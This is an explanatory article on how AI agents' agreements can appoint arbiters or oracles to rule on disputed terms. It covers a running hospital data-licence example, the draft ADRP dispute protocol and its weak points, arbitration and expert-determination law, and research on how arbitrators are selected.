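# Designated arbiters and oracles for disputed terms in agreements between AI agents

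## Why agents would let a third party say what a term means

An AI agent is an AI system that negotiates, buys, sells or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The agent's agreements bind the principal. Two agents can agree on the wording of a deal and later find that they understood a term differently. To prepare for this, they can name an arbiter in the agreement, a third party whose reading of a term both sides agree to accept. The arbiter can be an AI model that both trust, a panel of people, or a voting system on a blockchain. The clause that names the arbiter and sets what it may decide is called the appointing clause, and the arbiter's decision on a dispute is called a ruling.

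Suppose a hospital's agent licenses patient records to a research firm's agent for two years, "for research only". A third party or a program holds $100,000 in escrow until the parties meet the agreement's conditions or an arbiter rules. Partway through the licence, the firm's agent gets an update and starts to count a new line of business as research. The firm makes and sells synthetic patient records, which a model generates after learning from the real ones. The hospital's agent does not count this as research. Neither side has lied, and they agree on what the firm did, but the $100,000 depends on what "research" means.

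### Why the agreement did not settle it

The agents could have defined "research", and a line about synthetic records would have settled this dispute, but the next one would have been about something else. Economists call an agreement that fails to cover every case an incomplete contract, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why nearly all contracts are incomplete. People do not foresee every case, and thinking cases through and writing them down costs money. A court could not check some conditions at a reasonable price, and nobody can describe some others unambiguously. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

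An AI agent can draft faster and more cheaply than a lawyer, so the argument from cost is probably weaker when agents write the contracts. The argument from ambiguity is just as strong, because the words in a definition can themselves be disputed. If the licence had defined research as "systematic inquiry meant to produce general knowledge", the two agents could now be arguing about whether a synthetic dataset is general knowledge.

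Parties also leave gaps on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts whose parties know too little when they sign and expect a third-party adjudicator with better information to fill the gap later. The hospital, for example, may not know when it signs whether a buyer could trace synthetic records back to real patients, but an arbiter who rules a year later might.

Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, concluded that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do must specify who has the right to decide when they disagree (Nobel organisation, *Popular information*, 2016). Hart was mostly interested in giving that right to one of the parties, for instance through ownership of a machine or a firm, and whoever holds it can expect the better deal. This is the difficulty with the hospital's licence. If the firm may decide what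 "research" means, the hospital has licensed its records for anything the firm wants to sell. If the hospital may decide, the firm could lose its money over an ordinary clinical study. An outsider is attractive because neither side would agree to let the other decide.

### What a record of actions can prove

Much of the technology for commerce between agents produces proof of what an agent did. Typically, the agent's software keeps a log and signs it with a cryptographic key. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An outsider can replay the log and confirm which events it records and in what order.

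Even if the research firm had a perfect log of this kind, it would show only that the agent opened the hospital's records, trained a generator on them and delivered the output to a paying customer. The hospital would accept every entry and still claim the $100,000, because the dispute is over what a term in the agreement means.

A factual dispute is about what happened, such as whether the firm copied the records to a server abroad, which a log may settle. A semantic dispute is about whether what happened falls under a term of the agreement, such as whether selling synthetic records counts as research. As a rough test, a dispute is semantic if both sides would still disagree after watching a complete film of the events that they accept as genuine. Some disputes start as factual and become semantic. The hospital might ask whether the firm deleted the records on time, get proof that it did,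 and then learn that the firm kept the model it had trained on them. The dispute is then about what "delete the records" covers.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, builds on the same distinction between proving that an agent took certain actions and proving that those actions satisfied the agreement. Stone also says that about 40 percent of cases on Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, depend on ambiguous terms, but cites no dataset, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

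Agents can do without an arbiter when a program can test whether a term has been met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents don't need a judge, because a program on a blockchain can be the agreement, the escrow and the court. In its example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment with the program. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and pays. No such proof exists for "research", so somebody would have to judge what counts, and that somebody would be an arbiter. The paper also argues against using courts because nobody can sue an agent. That is true, but the agreement binds the hospital and the firm, and they can sue each other.

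### What an update adds

Two agents may interpret a term differently from the first day of their agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this semantic divergence, in which agents from different organisations use the same vocabulary, such as the field labels "deadline" and "authorised", with different meanings. Requiring both agents to use one message format does not help much, because the format specifies the label but not its meaning. The mismatch also goes unnoticed, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and has no reason to raise an alarm.

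The hospital's case is worse in one respect, since the two agents may have agreed on the term when they made the deal and diverged later through ontology drift. This is a change over time in the concepts a system uses to sort the world (its ontology), so that the same word comes to cover different cases. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early treatment of the underlying problem, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to work out what the goal now means before it can plan anything. An agreement written in the old concepts has the same problem, except that two parties with opposed interests have to work out what it means.

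Machine-learning researchers call a related problem concept drift, in which the data change and a model's predictions get worse. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) distinguishes this from the case relevant here, in which a stored transaction can stay the same but need a different label because somebody has changed the definition. The firm's sales of synthetic data, for example, might be identical before and after the update but classified differently.

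Principals often rent the model behind an agent from a provider, and *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns that providers update and replace hosted models on their own schedules, after which the same input may produce materially different output. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", in which the provider removes or replaces the model. In both cases the customer keeps using the same name, and nothing in the responses reveals the change. The paper cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023, which found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code.

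This is evidence that a model's behaviour changes without notice. Its reading of a contract term probably changes too, but whether it does, how far and how often would have to be measured separately.

Drift also removes a source of evidence about what a term meant. In a contract dispute between people, a court can ask the negotiators what they meant. An updated agent is not the system that negotiated the licence, and the provider may have withdrawn the earlier version when it released the new one. An independent arbiter does not change when one of the parties does. But arbiters can be updated too, and the most serious objection to naming one is that it only moves the drift to the arbiter.

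### Two models for a remedy

Commercial arbitration is the older of the two institutions that designers borrow from. Businesses agree in their contract that a private person or panel, rather than a court, will decide their disputes. This suits traders from different countries who don't want to plead in each other's courts, and it lets them choose someone who knows the trade. Courts enforce the decisions so that the loser can't simply ignore them. The Federal Arbitration Act provides for this in the United States, and the New York Convention of 1958 commits its member countries to enforce awards made abroad, with narrow exceptions. Arbitrators routinely decide what contract words mean, but they take months and charge accordingly, so they are poorly suited to agents that may make thousands of small deals a day.

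Blockchain oracles were developed for a different problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that can hold and pay out money. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains that every computer in the network must run the program and get the same result, but a query to an outside website could return different answers from one second to the next. A smart contract that should pay out if it rains therefore cannot look up the weather itself. This is called the oracle problem, and an oracle is a mechanism that supplies the program with the outside information it needs. Whoever controls the oracle controls the payout, and Kota cites losses of more than $400 million from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022.

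Designers built oracles to report facts, especially prices. According to Kota, automated feeds handle such structured data quickly and cheaply but struggle with ambiguous outcomes, while human arbitration can handle ambiguity but is slow and expensive. Prediction markets led oracles to take on ambiguous cases too, because customers of a market such as Polymarket can agree on what happened and still dispute the wording of the bet. An oracle that rules on wording does an arbitrator's job, but its ruling moves the escrow directly, without a court having to act.

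### The ontology agent

Computer scientists proposed a third party to manage agents' vocabularies long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote standards so that software agents from different makers could communicate. FIPA (2001) dates the first version of its ontology service to 1998 and lists that version as obsolete. Its replacement, FIPA (2000), specifies an "ontology agent" that keeps a set of public ontologies, answers questions about how terms relate, translates expressions between ontologies, and helps two agents find an ontology they share.

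The specification states that translation is "not always possible" and that an ontology agent may refuse any request. Its grades of translatability run from translation without loss down to "approximately translatable", which FIPA illustrates with coriander. Coriander is listed under parsley in an ontology for Chinese cooking, because cooks use the leaves, and under pepper in an ontology for European cooking, because cooks use only the seeds. Translating "coriander" as "coriander" is useful because it is the same plant, but some statements that are true in one ontology are false in the other. The hospital's agent and the firm's agent have the same problem with "research".

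Suguri, Kodama and colleagues built working software for the 1998 version of the FIPA Ontology Service and tried it on a sample online shop that combined several databases (*Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service*).

Unlike an arbiter, an ontology agent does not rule on disputes, and the parties do not have to accept its answers. It also works only with explicit ontologies, ones that somebody has written out. FIPA's text excludes concepts that exist only inside an agent's own code. A language model's concepts are of that kind, held in its numerical weights, so there is no written definition of "research" that a third party could fetch from each side and compare. An arbiter can still decide whether the word covers a particular case.

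### Who proposes arbiters now

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents deal with each other define key terms together and agree in advance whose reading is authoritative. Otherwise each principal can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and the problem goes unresolved. For high-value commitments, they recommend that the agreement name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods.

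*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers watch the market and flag anomalies, automated adjudicators freeze accounts or transactions and gather data, and human experts handle complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The system relies on tamper-proof records and mainly targets fraud and manipulation, so it suits factual disputes better than disputes over meaning, which would presumably go to the human experts. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sends disputes directly to people. In its worked scenario, a panel of three human reviewers has 72 hours to decide a dispute over a blocked payment of €340,000, and later panels may consult the decision as a precedent.

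Besides Stone's draft, two others propose protocols. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) sets out formats for filing disputes, submitting evidence and issuing awards. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that a signed permission and a signed receipt may not specify where or how an affected person can contest an action. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. The label does not imply endorsement by the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

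The company GenLayer offers a blockchain on which AI models jointly judge contracts that need interpretation. It says that widely used standards for agent payments, identity and communication either omit dispute resolution or leave it to someone else. GenLayer sells dispute resolution, so it benefits if this gap seems large, but Pinto, an independent researcher, describes a similar gap.

Few such systems are in use, and those are new. Stone's protocol has yet to go through a 90-day trial before its general release. Even the agreements that such arbiters would interpret are only beginning to appear. Reid and colleagues cite Pactum, a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

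## From the appointing clause to an enforced ruling

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), which Stone revised in September 2026, covers the whole process from an appointing clause to a payment out of escrow. It is a proposal from one vendor, SwarmSync.AI, which employs Stone and would select the protocol's first arbiters. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission with no intended status, so it has no standing as a standard, but it is detailed enough to show where a dispute over a word can go wrong.

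### Before anything is in dispute

ADRP's appointing clause is a separate file, the Arbitration Mandate. A principal signs the mandate when deploying its agent, before anyone knows what the agent will buy or from whom. The mandate names the pool of arbiters, the governing law, the fees and the language. It also sets the transaction values at which the procedure changes, and what happens if the arbiters miss their deadline. A hash of the mandate goes into the credential the agent presents to other agents. Without that hash, an agent can make only deals that settle instantly, for which ADRP has no dispute procedure.

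Each principal signs only its own mandate. In the first version every mandate points to the same pool, so the two sides can't name different arbiters. They could still name different governing laws, or different consequences for a missed deadline, and the draft has no rule for choosing between them.

In April, Stone presented the mandate as a written agreement that satisfies the Federal Arbitration Act and so makes ADRP enforceable without new legislation. The September revision instead leaves enforceability to each jurisdiction's law and recommends a legal review before anyone relies on it.

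### Sorting, filing and evidence

ADRP separates disputes that a program can settle from those that need an arbiter. A program handles broken hash chains, invalid signatures, expired or revoked credentials, timestamps in the wrong order, and oracle data that contradicts the log. It also handles complaints that an agent went beyond its permitted scope, which assumes that software can test the scope. An arbiter handles work that fails the agreed criteria, criteria that are missing, vague or contradictory, late delivery, and work that meets every criterion but is no use to the buyer. This division roughly matches the one between factual and semantic disputes, except that late delivery goes to an arbiter even though it is usually a matter of fact.

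For deals of up to $1,000, the arbiter is a panel of AI models, which has four hours to rule. For larger deals, it is a panel of people, which has 24 hours. The members of both panels are chosen at random.

Only a principal, or someone it has authorised in advance, such as an outside lawyer, can file a dispute. This is because an agent carries out a deal but is not legally a party to it. An agent that notices a problem can send a flag, a signed message of at most one kilobyte. The flag lapses after 72 hours in the lower tier, or 14 days in the higher one, unless the principal acts on it. Filing costs 10 percent of the deal's value, up to $100 for a case before models and $1,000 for a case before people. A filer who wins gets the fee back. The hospital would therefore pay $1,000 to contest its $100,000.

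Both sides then submit evidence, up to a total of 20 files and 10 megabytes. Each file becomes an entry in a new chain that starts from the last hash of the agent's original log, so the files are as hard to alter as the log.

### From a ruling to a payment

A ruling in ADRP is a signed file with one of three verdicts: release the money to the seller, refund it to the buyer, or split it. The file includes a hash of the written reasons, the arbiter's credential, and the last hash of the agent's log. The log may record a delivery as successful even though the arbiter found it unsatisfactory. ADRP leaves that entry unchanged, because editing it would break the log's hash chain. Software that needs the outcome looks for the latest valid ruling that points to the log, and follows the ruling where the two conflict. Both the log and the ruling stay on file. If the arbiter later loses its credential,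 the ruling still stands, because the software checks the credential as of the day of signing.

A function named verify_resolution turns the ruling into a payment instruction, which the escrow holder carries out. It first confirms that the ruling belongs to this dispute, recomputes the hashes, and verifies the signatures on the filing and the exhibits. It also checks that a trusted registry had accredited the arbiter at the time, and that the shares in a split add up to the whole sum. Anyone with the files can run the function offline and should get the same instruction.

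ADRP sends cases to panels, but the function verifies only one arbiter's signature on the ruling. It doesn't count the panel's votes or check that the signer was assigned to the case. As published, it would accept a ruling signed by one accredited arbiter even if the rest of the panel had voted the other way. Requiring signatures from a majority of the panel would fix this.

### The wrong Portland

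In the draft's worked example, a small business sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland". The owner means Portland, Oregon, but the order doesn't name a state, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. Everyone agrees on what happened. The dispute is semantic and concerns which city "Portland" refers to in the order.

The agent flags the problem, and the owner files a dispute and pays the 10 percent fee, $25. The owner submits the order and the log of the agent's reasoning. The hotel's side points out that the order's list of acceptance criteria is empty. The panel of models finds that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the owner meant Oregon. It splits the money 70/30, so the owner gets $175 back and the hotel keeps $75. Because the owner asked for a full refund and didn't get one, Stone classes the claim as "novel-but-lost", which costs the owner half the fee,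 $12.50.

The owner paid $275 and got back $187.50, so a useless room cost $87.50 instead of $250. These figures leave out the arbiters' pay, which is 2 percent of the deal, or $5. ADRP takes it from the losing side, but has no rule for which side has lost when a panel splits the money. Either side could appeal within 12 hours for another $37.50, and the result would be final.

The ruling is hard to defend. The hotel supplied the room that the buyer's own agent had booked, but lost $175. In ordinary commercial law, what an agent does within its authority binds its principal. A court would ask what the order meant to a reasonable person who received it, and would give little weight to a state that the buyer had in mind but never mentioned. Stone's imaginary panel gave the buyer's private intention most of the weight. Nothing in the mandate prevents this, because it contains no standard for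 interpreting a disputed term.

### Weak points in the design

Automatic settlement works only if principals write criteria that software can test. ADRP accepts text patterns, required data formats and small programs that check the delivery as criteria. A required "state" field would have caught the Portland mistake. Stone warns against promising that more than 90 percent of disputes will settle automatically, and calls this the most dangerous claim anyone deploying ADRP could make. The draft gives two estimates of the chance that a typical order has good enough criteria, one of 35 to 45 percent and one of 25 percent. Both are guesses by members of a panel of agents whose brainstorming session produced the design. The draft also relies on its 40 percent figure for ambiguous cases on Kleros, but it cites only Kleros's home page, so the figure remains untraced.

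Better criteria would have helped the hospital less. A program might be able to test whether the firm sells data derived from the records, but not whether its other activities count as research.

The draft also contradicts itself about missed deadlines. Under its table of parameters, the buyer gets a refund if the panel is late, but under its text, a missed deadline must not decide the case by default, and the recommended course is to hold the money and appoint a new panel. Stone's April version required a refund in both places, so the September revision apparently corrected the text and missed the table. One developer following the draft could refund the buyer while another held the money. In the hospital's licence, the firm is the buyer, so if the table applied, it could recover its $100,000 by delaying the panel past the 24-hour deadline.

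Disputants will also exploit the division between claims that a program settles and claims that an arbiter settles. Stone expects this, and requires software to reclassify or reject a claim whose label doesn't match its evidence. But the labels overlap. In April, Stone listed scope complaints under both kinds of claim. ADRP gives them to a program. Suppose the hospital complains that the firm's agent went beyond its permitted scope, which is research. If the program only checks that a "purpose" field contains the word "research", and the firm's agent always enters that word, the program clears the firm and no arbiter considers what the word means.

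Two rules in the September draft also overlap when work passes every check but is useless. One settles the dispute automatically, and the other sends it to an arbiter. The seller will cite the first rule and the buyer will cite the second.

ADRP also suits one-off purchases better than long agreements. Its longest window for filing a dispute is 14 days, and its longest escrow period is 21 days. The hospital and the firm began their dispute partway through a two-year licence, after an update that neither could have disputed in the first 14 days.

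### What an appointing clause has to settle

ADRP specifies who rules, how fast and at what price. An appointing clause for a disputed term must also specify other things, starting with the exact question to be decided.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) model clause for commercial contracts, as given in its *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, covers "any controversy or claim arising out of or relating to this contract". That breadth is sensible for a full arbitration, where the parties want one forum for everything. For a quick ruling on one term, a narrow question is better, such as "Is this activity research under the licence, yes or no?" Kleros' *Policy writing guide* recommends giving jurors as few choices as possible, usually two, so that votes don't split among similar answers. A yes-or-no question also prevents the arbiter from dividing the money to keep both sides happy. Kleros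 also advises people who set up a new court to anticipate ambiguous cases and tell jurors how to treat them. The clause then has to specify what happens to the escrow under each answer.

The arbiter also needs to know which meaning of a term to apply. Courts usually start from what the words would have meant to reasonable people in the parties' position when they signed. This protects the hospital against an update to the firm's agent, but it helps little with products that barely existed at signing. Using the current meaning keeps up with practice, but it lets a change in usage move money that neither side agreed to put at risk. Reading a term by its purpose handles new cases best and leaves the arbiter the most freedom.

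Costa Rica and Nicaragua disputed this choice at the International Court of Justice. A treaty of 1858 gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan River for purposes of "comercio", or commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods and did not cover carrying tourists. In 2009 the court ruled that the word did cover carrying tourists. It reasoned that states which use a general word in a treaty with no end date presumably expect its meaning to evolve. That presumption would be much weaker for a two-year licence, so parties who want a term to take its meaning at the time of a dispute should say so in the clause.

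An update can remove the agent that negotiated the deal, so the rules on evidence should require a record of what that agent understood by "research". The parties can save the messages the agents exchanged before signing. On signing day, they can also put a few sample cases to both agents and attach the answers to the agreement. This takes little effort, and any cases on which the agents disagree would be worth discussing before anyone signs.

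### Arbitrator or expert

How final a ruling is depends partly on the arbiter's legal role. An arbitrator hears both sides and issues an award. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), more than 170 jurisdictions can recognise and enforce such awards under the New York Convention, and a court can annul an award for lack of jurisdiction, lack of due process, or conflict with public policy. The post also argues that crowdsourced votes like those on Kleros do not produce arbitral awards.

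In the United States, courts generally will not overturn an award just because the arbitrator misread the contract. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), an arbitrator had read a doctor's contract with a health insurer as permitting class arbitration, in which one claimant acts for many. The insurer asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The Court unanimously refused because the arbitrator had interpreted the contract, and it did not have to decide whether his interpretation was correct.

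Businesses appoint experts for narrower jobs, such as valuing shares or settling a figure in the accounts. An expert has only the powers that the contract gives, and can investigate alone without holding a hearing unless the contract requires one. The result binds the parties as part of their contract. To enforce it, the winner has to sue on the contract, because the New York Convention does not apply. The leading English case is *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992). Independent accountants had determined, without giving reasons, a sales figure on which the price of some shares depended, and one side wanted to show that they were wrong. The Court of Appeal held both sides to the figure because the accountants had done what the contract required. A determination does not bind the parties if the expert answered a different question from the one in the contract, for instance by valuing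 shares in the wrong company.

The research question is narrow enough for an expert. If everything at stake is in escrow, using an expert is also simpler, because the money moves without a court. An arbitrator's status becomes useful when the escrow is not enough, for example if the hospital wants more than $100,000 in damages or the firm has to recover a mistaken payment from an organisation abroad.

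The more final the ruling, the more the parties need written reasons. Horton (2026) points out in *Do Arbitrators Follow the Law?* that arbitration is private, usually confidential, and often ends in awards without reasons, which makes it hard to assess whether arbitrators apply the law. The two agents would also learn from written reasons how to use the disputed word in their next licence.

In the United States, a court decides whether a dispute falls within the arbitrator's remit unless the parties have clearly given that question to the arbitrator, a rule that goes back to *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995). Courts can usually review an expert's view of the limits of its own job. Vague drafting can lead to expensive litigation. New Law Journal's *Courts favour common sense over clumsy clauses* (2026) describes *Ropa v Kharis Solutions*, in which a contract suggested that disputes "may" go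 to mediation before arbitration. The Commercial Court in London held that arbitration was compulsory.

### A clause for the hospital's licence

A clause for the running example could read as follows.

> 1. If the parties disagree about whether an activity is "research", either principal may ask the arbiter listed in the schedule one question: "Is this activity research under the licence, yes or no?"
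> 2. The arbiter gives "research" the meaning that a reasonable hospital and a reasonable research firm would have given it on the signing day. If that does not settle the question, the arbiter decides whether the activity serves the purpose of the licence, which is to produce medical knowledge for publication.
> 3. The arbiter may consider the licence, the messages between the agents before signing, the ten sample cases in the schedule with both agents' signing-day answers, the firm's signed log, and a statement of up to 3,000 words from each principal. An agent's later use of the word is not evidence of its signing-day meaning.
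> 4. If the answer is no, the escrow pays the hospital $100,000. If the answer is yes, the money stays in escrow on the ordinary terms of the licence.
> 5. The arbiter acts as an arbitrator and not as an expert, and gives a ruling with written reasons within 14 days. The ruling is final. If the arbiter misses the deadline, the escrow keeps the money and the substitute listed in the schedule takes over.
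> 6. The arbiter decides whether a dispute falls under paragraph 1. The courts of Massachusetts decide all other disputes, including any dispute about whether the log is genuine.

If the firm sells synthetic records and publishes nothing, the hospital would probably win under paragraph 2. The firm could reply that its customers use the records for research that they do publish, and an arbiter might accept that. The clause leaves the result uncertain but rules out some bad arguments. The firm can't rely on its agent's update, and it can't claim a refund on the ground that a panel was slow. Paragraph 2 has vague words of its own, such as "reasonable" and "medical knowledge".

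Paragraph 5 may cause problems if the arbiter is a model. French law, for example, requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. The parties could appoint the model as an expert instead and give up enforcement under the New York Convention, or have a person review the model's answer and issue the award. The AAA takes the second approach with its AI Arbitrator, which analyses the submissions before a human arbitrator issues the final award. The service accepts eligible two-party commercial disputes that are decided on documents alone.

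### What is live

ADRP is still a draft awaiting its trial, and three other projects cover parts of the same route.

Vivek Kotecha of Consulate submitted the Agentic Dispute Protocol to the IETF as an Internet-Draft in October 2025, with an expiry date of 17 April 2026. It standardises the messages in a case and leaves the rules of decision, the fees and the workings of any AI arbiter to whoever runs the service. Each filing must name a method, such as expert determination or binding arbitration. Kotecha reserves expert determination for technical disputes with objective measures, such as a server that responds too slowly, and arbitration for disputes that need legal or subjective judgment. The hospital's case would therefore go to arbitration. Every member of a panel must sign the award, and the service checks all the signatures, which avoids the gap in ADRP's payment check. The draft cites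 a "Federal Dispute Act", presumably meaning the Federal Arbitration Act. It reports only one production deployment so far, at Kotecha's own company.

The Legal Context Protocol, which the AAA and the company Integra Ledger look after, deals with an earlier step. It is meant to let agents find the terms of a deal and prove afterwards which terms applied. A seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. In *The Standard*, a preview of the protocol's specification, the only required entry in that file is a link to the terms. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published at the launch in June 2026, explains that the record of a payment then includes a hash of the exact terms. Either side can recompute the hash from its own copy. An optional entry, described in the protocol's *Level 4*, gives the method for resolving disputes, the jurisdiction and a hash of the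 dispute clause.

This would give the hospital proof of the wording of all six paragraphs, but it would not help it determine what "research" means. The AAA says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol does not deal with models' mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. The specification and a reference implementation are available, and contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

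Circle, which issues the dollar-backed digital currency USDC, is planning a project for its blockchain, Arc, to settle disputes over AI agents' work. In an interview published on 17 October 2026, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that AI jurors or arbitrators, alongside human arbitrators, would review contested work and decide whether to release the payment. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), he did not present the project as a service that anyone can use yet. Arc is running, but EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) reports that Circle told investors on 4 November that a part of it for agents, with identity checks, mandates from users and records of what agents do, was still in progress.

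## Choosing the arbiter

The clause for the hospital's licence leaves the arbiter to be named in a schedule, and the choice of arbiter can matter as much as the clause's wording. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019 between financial advisers and customers in the American brokerage industry, where customers must take their disputes to arbitration. The characteristics of the case explained some of the variation in awards, and the arbitrator's identity explained a further 36 percent. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

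### Before the dispute or after it

The hospital and the firm can agree on an arbiter more easily before signing, when neither knows which cases will come up and a side that refuses every candidate loses the deal. Once the dispute over synthetic records has begun, the hospital wants an arbiter who reads "research" narrowly and the firm wants one who reads it broadly. Each then has a reason to refuse the other's candidates, and a side that gains from delay can refuse everyone.

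Some parties know less than others about which reading they will want. A data broker that buys licences one week and sells them the next has no lasting interest in a broad or a narrow reading. The hospital only sells, so it can guess that a narrow reading will usually suit it. It won't be indifferent, but it should still find agreement easier before signing.

An early choice of arbiter also has to be hard to undo. ADRP lets a principal replace its mandate at any time, but Stone keeps already authorised deals under the old mandate, so nobody can switch arbiters for those deals after seeing a dispute coming.

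### Ways of choosing

The simplest method is for both sides to name one arbiter together. If they can't agree, the clause needs a fallback, usually an institution that appoints one for them.

In large commercial arbitrations, each side often appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a chair. Each side then has someone on the panel who will take its arguments seriously, but if the two appointees disagree, the chair decides. With models this would be mostly wasteful, because the hospital would look for the model with the narrowest reading of "research" and the firm for the one with the broadest. The chair would then decide the dispute, and the parties would have paid for two extra opinions.

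In striking, an institution supplies a list of names, usually an odd number, and the sides take turns deleting names until one is left.

ADRP draws arbitrators at random from a pool that SwarmSync publishes. When a principal files a dispute, the software feeds a hash of the filing into a verifiable random function, and the output determines which arbitrators are picked. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the output, but it comes with a proof that anyone can check. Neither side can choose its arbitrators, and an outsider can confirm that nobody swapped the names. An appeal draws from a different part of the pool.

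The draft does not specify who holds the key. Changing one word of a filing changes its hash, so a dishonest key holder could tell a favoured filer which wording would produce a friendly panel. Adding a random number that becomes public only after the filing would prevent this.

The makeup of the pool is a bigger problem. If 60 percent of the arbitrators in a large pool favour buyers, a random panel of five will have a majority that favours buyers 68 percent of the time. The draw gives every arbitrator an equal chance of selection but still puts sellers at a disadvantage. According to Stone, it also does not remove the risk of a single operator capturing the pool.

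Finally, a whole market can use a standing committee, which exists before any particular contract and rules on the same term for everyone. The main example comes from credit derivatives.

### Striking from a list of five models

Suppose an institution offers the hospital and the firm five models. In tests on sample disputes, Model A ruled for the buyer (here the firm) in 30 percent of cases, B in 40, C in 50, D in 60 and E in 70. Each side may strike two models, and the hospital goes first.

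If both sides know the rates, the hospital strikes E and D, the firm strikes A and B, and C is left. The firm wins half the time, and it makes no difference who goes first.

Now suppose that only the hospital knows the rates and the firm strikes at random. The hospital removes E, the firm removes one of the other four, the hospital removes the friendliest model to buyers that is left, and the firm removes one of the last two. Models D and E can't survive this. A and B each survive with a probability of 3/8, and C with a probability of 1/4. The firm's average chance of winning is therefore

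3/8 × 30% + 3/8 × 40% + 1/4 × 50% = 38.75%.

With $100,000 at stake, the hospital's knowledge is worth $11,250 on average. If the firm strikes first and the hospital last, the firm's chance of winning drops to 36 percent. A random draw from the same five models would give the firm a 50 percent chance whatever either side knew, so a party that suspects it knows less than the other side should ask for a draw.

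### When both sides know the candidates

In the example, whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. Real parties also share some interests, since both want an arbiter who is competent, quick and cheap, and this can lead them to use their strikes tactically. If both know that one candidate is incompetent, each may save a strike and leave the other to remove that candidate.

In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) tested a version of striking that arbitration agencies commonly use. Both sides get the same list, and each secretly vetoes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank gets the job. The researchers compared this with their own method, shortlisting, in which one side picks three of five candidates and the other chooses one of those three.

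The experiment included 158 students at New York University, 70 for the first method and 88 for shortlisting. For 40 rounds with changing partners, pairs chose among five options worth between nothing and $1 to each player. An outcome counted as bad if another option would have been better for both players, or if it was worse for one player than that player's middle choice.

| How the players' preferences compared | Bad outcomes, veto and rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
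|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with an obvious compromise | 12% | 11% |
| Partly overlapping | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better each time, though the difference in the third row could be chance. Under veto and rank, at most half of the players submitted their true preferences, and with partly overlapping preferences only 26 percent did. Practice helped only when preferences were completely opposed, with bad outcomes falling from 41 percent early in the session to 11 percent late in it.

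Professionals seem to use tactics too. In New Jersey public-sector labour cases, De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer had the same two arbitrators on its list twice and neither was selected in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these instances.

The students could see what every option was worth to both players, so the experiment does not show what happens when one side lacks that information. In the example with five models, shortlisting would not help much if only the hospital knew the rates. The hospital would shortlist A, B and C, the firm would pick one blindly, and the firm's chance of winning would be 40 percent.

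### When only one side knows them

Brokerage customers are often in the firm's position. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs the arbitrations, generates a random list of arbitrators and lets each side strike some of them. Egan and colleagues found that arbitrators who favour the industry were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who favour customers. If customers and brokers were equally informed, an arbitrator's leaning would not affect selection, because each side would strike the other's favourites. In the cases where the researchers could see the whole list, they found that brokers were better at striking arbitrators who favoured customers, which explained the difference. The brokers' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in it.

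Arbitrators also have a reason to lean towards brokers, because they earn fees only when selected, and brokers notice how they rule while most customers don't. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this market to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 percent of that difference comes from brokers striking arbitrators more effectively than customers do, and 40 percent from the whole pool's lean towards brokers, which even a well-informed customer can't escape.

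The same model predicts that some well-meant reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would earn more by pleasing brokers. Giving each side more strikes would also hurt customers. These predictions depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the 50 percent difference in selection. If both sides are well informed, competition between arbitrators pushes them towards the middle instead.

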